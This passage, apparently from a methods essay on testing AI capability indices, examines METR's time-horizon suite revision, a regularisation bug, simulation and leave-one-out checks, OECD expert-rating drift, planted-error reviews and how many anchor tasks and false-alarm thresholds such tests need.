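METR also notes that the new horizons generally lie within the old confidence intervals. This is a lenient test because the intervals show how much a horizon might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas TH1.1 keeps 155 of the 170 old tasks, some of them updated. Even so, GPT-4 1106's new horizon of 3.6 minutes is below its old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes.

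To isolate the change of software, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both programs, and three of them on the new tasks as well:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | 6 min | 5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min | 116 min | 119 min |
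| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 min | 164 min | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 270 min | – | – |

METR concludes that the software caused a relatively small share of the changes. The results on the new tasks support this, since switching software raised o3's horizon by only 3%. On the old tasks, though, the same switch lowered o3's horizon by 17% and GPT-4o's by 35%, and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 34%. Some of this is chance, because a model's results vary between attempts at the same tasks. But the effect of one component may also depend on the others, so a builder should test each change with both the old and the new version of everything else where possible.

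METR ran GPT-4 0314 on the new tasks with the old software, shortly before the model became unavailable. The 35% fall in the model's horizon therefore can't come from the new software.

METR's release doesn't isolate the effect of the new time estimates, because the tasks and the human times changed together and no comparison varies only the times. If METR had doubled all 26 time estimates and those tasks were spread evenly through the old suite, horizons would have risen by roughly 11% (2^(26/170) ≈ 1.11), as much as the whole change for Claude Opus 4.5. The real revisions may have been smaller or may have partly cancelled each other out.

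This would be easy to check because a new human time doesn't require new attempts by the models. For the 13 tasks where only the time changed, an analyst can insert the new times into the old data and refit the curves. The 13 tasks that also got a new definition are harder because the models attempted the old version. Refitting would show how far the new times moved each horizon, but an analyst would have to time people to learn whether the new times are more accurate than the old ones. Kinniment and colleagues changed the suite again in November 2026, and that revision needs the same breakdown.

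### Recovering known values from simulated data

In a simulation test, the builder invents models with known horizons and slopes, uses the formula to generate passes and failures on the real list of tasks, and runs the analysis code on the results. The code should return those horizons and slopes, though not exactly for a single simulated dataset, because chance affects each one. If single results scatter by a factor of 1.5, the average of 200 is accurate to about 3%.

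Such a test would have exposed the mistake that METR fixed on 3 March 2026. According to METR's March note, the code maximised

C × (log-likelihood) − (slope)²

with C set to 10. The log-likelihood measures how well the curve fits the results, and the second term is a penalty for steep curves. Statisticians call this *regularisation* and often use it deliberately to stop a model from fitting noise, but here it made every curve too shallow. METR fixed the problem by raising C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

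A simplified suite shows what the simulation would have found. Suppose the tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 minute to about 17 hours, every simulated model has a slope of 0.6, and the penalty lowers the fitted slope to 0.5:

| True horizon | Average success rate | Recovered horizon | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 17% | 1.6 minutes | −21% |
| 32 minutes | 50% | 32 minutes | None |
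| 8 h 32 min | 83% | 10 h 50 min | +27% |

The penalty applies only to the slope, so the curve's average predicted success still has to match the model's actual average. To keep that average, a flatter curve has to cross 50% at a longer task for a strong model that passes 83% of the time, and at a shorter task for a weak model. The 80% horizons come out too short for all three models.

METR describes the same pattern in its real results. Correcting the mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so the mistake had raised them by up to 25%. Claude Opus 4.6's published horizon fell from 14 hours 30 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes. A test with only mid-range models could have missed the problem in the 50% horizons, so the simulated models should cover the whole range of the suite.

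The tests should also include simulated models that don't follow the assumed curve. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty is flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. Simulating this flat stretch would show how far METR's usual curve misplaces horizons even when the code is correct.

The simulation test would not expose biased experts because the builder supplies the correct task lengths along with the simulated results. Doubling every task-length label would show how the index responds to a twofold bias, but not whether the real experts have that bias.

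### Leaving out experts and estimated tasks

Next, the builder recalculates the index several times, leaving out a different expert each time. Suppose five experts estimate that a task takes 6, 7, 8, 8 and 40 hours. Their geometric mean is 10.1 hours. Without the last expert it falls to 7.2, while removing any of the others gives between 10.8 and 11.6. The published number depends much more on the last expert than on any other, but that expert may be the only one who noticed a difficult step, which is a reason to ask about the estimate rather than delete it.

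If only one expert estimated each task, leaving out an expert also removes all of that expert's tasks. The builder should record who estimated what and assign tasks at random. Without random assignment, one expert may get all the hard tasks, and the test can't separate that expert's influence from the effect of the tasks.

METR has run a similar test on groups of tasks. When it excluded the 34 publicly available tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR traced this drop almost entirely to the machine learning problems in RE-Bench, including one that Opus 4.6 solved on every attempt and its predecessor had never solved. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can matter. METR set the lengths of these five problems by convention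 instead of measuring them, so a leading model's score depends heavily on unmeasured values.

Recomputing the index on measured tasks only would remove about 66 tasks from TH1.1. The horizons would move somewhat even if every estimate were perfect. For comparison, the builder can remove the same number of measured tasks of similar length, chosen at random, and repeat this a few hundred times. If dropping the estimated tasks moves the horizons further than nearly all the random removals do, the estimated tasks differ in some way. As the earlier proof showed, the cause could be biased labels or tasks that are unusually easy or hard for AI.

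This comparison should work for the shorter tasks, most of which people have finished under timed conditions. It can't work for tasks of eight hours or more, because METR has measured at most five of them, and any horizon above eight hours would be little more than extrapolation.

### Asking about old items again

The builder can test for drift in the judgments by mixing some old items into a new round and asking experts to judge them without seeing the earlier answers. Task times suit this test well because a task's true length stays the same as long as its definition does. If the new estimates average 30% higher than the old ones, something about the experts or the instructions has changed.

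Ratings of AI are harder to repeat because AI changes. OECD's *Changes in AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy between 2016 and 2021* compares two rounds of expert ratings on the same test for adults. In 2016, 11 computer scientists rated whether AI could answer the numeracy questions, and 15 experts did so in the follow-up. The share of questions that a majority of experts said AI could solve fell by 14 percentage points overall and by 35 on the hardest questions.

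OECD's *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education* calls a decline in AI's numeracy capabilities since 2016 "implausible" and reports that, judging by the experts' discussion, they had probably changed little. The lower ratings may have come from the rating scale, the instructions or the panel, all of which the OECD had changed. The report also suggests that the experts in 2016 may have overestimated AI because there was little research on such problems.

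Six experts took part in both rounds, and their majority votes show a rise instead of a fall. On questions of medium difficulty, for example, AI's score went from 54% to 93%. The table gives each expert's average rating and shows what happens to the group's average change, which is +8 points, when we leave that expert out:

| Expert | 2016 | 2021 | Average change without this expert |
|---|---|---|---|
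| Ernest Davis | 19% | 48% | +4 points |
| Ken Forbus | 51% | 98% | +1 point |
| Art Graesser | 21% | 59% | +2 points |
| Jerry Hobbs | 98% | 95% | +11 points |
| Vasile Rus | 70% | 2% | +24 points |
| Jim Spohrer | 91% | 98% | +9 points |

The measured improvement in AI is large or very small depending on which expert we remove. Rus's ratings fell because he had understood the question differently. He explained that in 2021 he had imagined a more general system. The OECD found no statistically significant change among the six experts.

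The repeated ratings are easier to believe in literacy. AI's score rose from 55% to 80% for the full panels and from 48% to 85% for the six repeat experts, and large language models had improved a great deal in the meantime. Rus lowered his ratings here too, for the same reason, but the overall rise didn't depend on him.

The OECD could have isolated the effect of changing the instructions by randomly assigning half of the 2021 panel the old instructions and the other half the new ones. It could also have asked the experts about a fixed target, such as techniques published by the end of 2016, though they may find it hard to ignore what they have learned since. Neither step would reveal an error that the experts made in both years.

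### Planted errors

A quicker alternative to blind re-estimation is to show experts the existing values and ask whether they look right. A builder can measure how well such a review works by planting errors in the values. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) did this in a July study of an AI judge for teaching videos. Twelve experts rated 12 videos on ten criteria from 1 to 5. They then saw the AI's ratings and reasons, stated how far they agreed, and could revise their own ratings. The researchers had changed some of the AI's ratings by at least two points, and 26 of these planted errors were valid after screening. They had warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but had not told them that anyone had altered its ratings.

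The experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They flagged 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point ones. In a random pair of one planted error and one correct rating, the error received lower agreement about 77% of the time. But the experts revised their own ratings in only 21% of cases after seeing a planted error, and in 17% after seeing a correct rating.

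Leaving a rating unchanged is often the right response to a planted error, because the experts had given their own rating before seeing the AI's. The low revision rate for correct AI ratings is more worrying, since the experts' first ratings on the unaltered items were off by 0.87 points on average. After the experts saw the AI's ratings, their average error fell to 0.73 points and they agreed more with each other. Dong and colleagues had no control group that rated the videos twice without AI, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The correct values also came from one researcher who had read the AI's comments. The improvement shrinks from 0.14 points to between 0.05 and 0.10 when measured against the experts' own first ratings.

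Index builders should store experts' objections separately from their revised values, because experts made no revision for more than half of the planted errors they flagged. A builder who looked only for changed numbers would have missed those errors.

The catch rate also helps to estimate how many real errors remain. If reviewers find 44% of planted errors and 11 real ones, there were probably about 25 real ones, so about 14 remain, assuming real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. Errors that experts share are harder to catch. In one biology video, the narrator placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of the cell cycle. All 12 experts initially accepted this, while the AI judge flagged it. Likewise, reviewers who believe that a 4-hour task takes 8 hours will see nothing wrong with an 8-hour label.

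### How many anchors a test needs

METR could run the last test without timing anyone new, because tasks people have already finished can serve as anchor items for experts who haven't seen the results.

The number of anchors depends on the smallest bias the builder wants to detect. For a bias by a factor of k, it is

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) × s / ln k]²

Here s is the standard deviation of the errors in natural logarithms, which is 1.05 in METR's comparison. The value 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which gives a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no bias. The value 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it detects a real bias of size k four times in five.

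For a 1.5-fold bias, ln k is 0.405, so n = (2.94/0.405)², or about 53 anchors. A twofold bias needs about 18. With only 5 anchors, the smallest bias the test would detect this reliably is about 3.7-fold.

These figures assume that the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale and are independent across anchors, and that the builder knows s in advance. They also assume that the anchors represent the tasks that matter and that each anchor has one estimate. If the builder calculates s from the anchors, the numbers rise to about 55 and 20, and five anchors can detect only a bias of nearly sixfold or more.

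Averaging several experts' estimates for each anchor reduces s, but only to the extent that their errors are independent. In the earlier invented example, five anchors were enough to reveal a twofold bias because the panel's errors varied from task to task by a factor of only about 1.3. A builder can't count on variation that small. If a vague task description misleads the whole panel in the same way, the builder will need more anchors rather than more experts.

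The requirement applies separately to each group of tasks that might have its own bias. To detect a twofold bias on tasks of eight hours or more, METR would need about 18 measured tasks of that length. It has at most five, so a test that found no bias would still not rule out a threefold error.

### Thresholds and false alarms

A suite of many checks will sometimes raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. If 20 independent checks each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Checks that use the same data tend to fail together, which lowers this figure somewhat.

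METR's comparison of its old and new evaluation software shows why the number of checks matters. Average scores differed on 82 tasks, and the difference was statistically significant for 3. At the 5% level we would expect about 4 by chance, so these 3 tasks are no cause for concern. METR also compared scores for each of the five models and found that GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under the old software. Two or more false alarms in five independent tests would happen about 2% of the time, so the change of software probably affected those two models' scores.

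Some checks need no statistics. For example, the old code should reproduce the old scores exactly from the old data, and any difference counts as a failure. When a test involves new attempts by models, the builder can first run the unchanged version several times and set the failure threshold just outside the range of those results.

For statistical checks, the simplest method is to divide the 5% false-alarm threshold among them. With 20 checks, each gets a threshold of 0.25%, and the chance of any false alarm falls to about 5%. But the tests then need more data to keep the same power. Detecting a twofold bias requires about 34 anchors instead of 18, and detecting a 1.5-fold bias requires about 100.

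It may be more practical to keep the 5% threshold and repeat the check on new data after a first alarm. If an alarm counts only when the repeat is also significant and in the same direction, the chance of a false alarm across 20 checks is about 2.5%. This adds work only after an alarm, but a small bias may not be significant both times. Whichever method the builder chooses, they have to write down the thresholds before anyone sees the new scores. They should also write down how large an effect matters, such as a 10% change in the doubling time, because even trivial differences are significant in a large enough dataset.

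When a check crosses its threshold, the builder should hold back the new scores and repeat the check to rule out a mistake in running it. If it fails again, the builder should undo the changes one at a time until it passes. If the cause is a fault in the code, the builder should fix it, recalculate every affected score and record the correction publicly, as METR did in March. The simulated data that exposed the fault should then stay in the test suite permanently.

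An alarm about judgment needs more care, because removing the expert or anchor that caused it would make the test pass without correcting anything. If old items get different answers in a new round, the builder should ask the experts how they understood the question, and publish the old and new series side by side until the cause is clear. If the anchors show a shared bias, the builder should measure it again on fresh anchors before correcting the index, since the first estimate may be too high. With 18 anchors and a true bias of 1.5-fold, for example, only a measured bias above about 1.6-fold would cross the threshold for overestimation.
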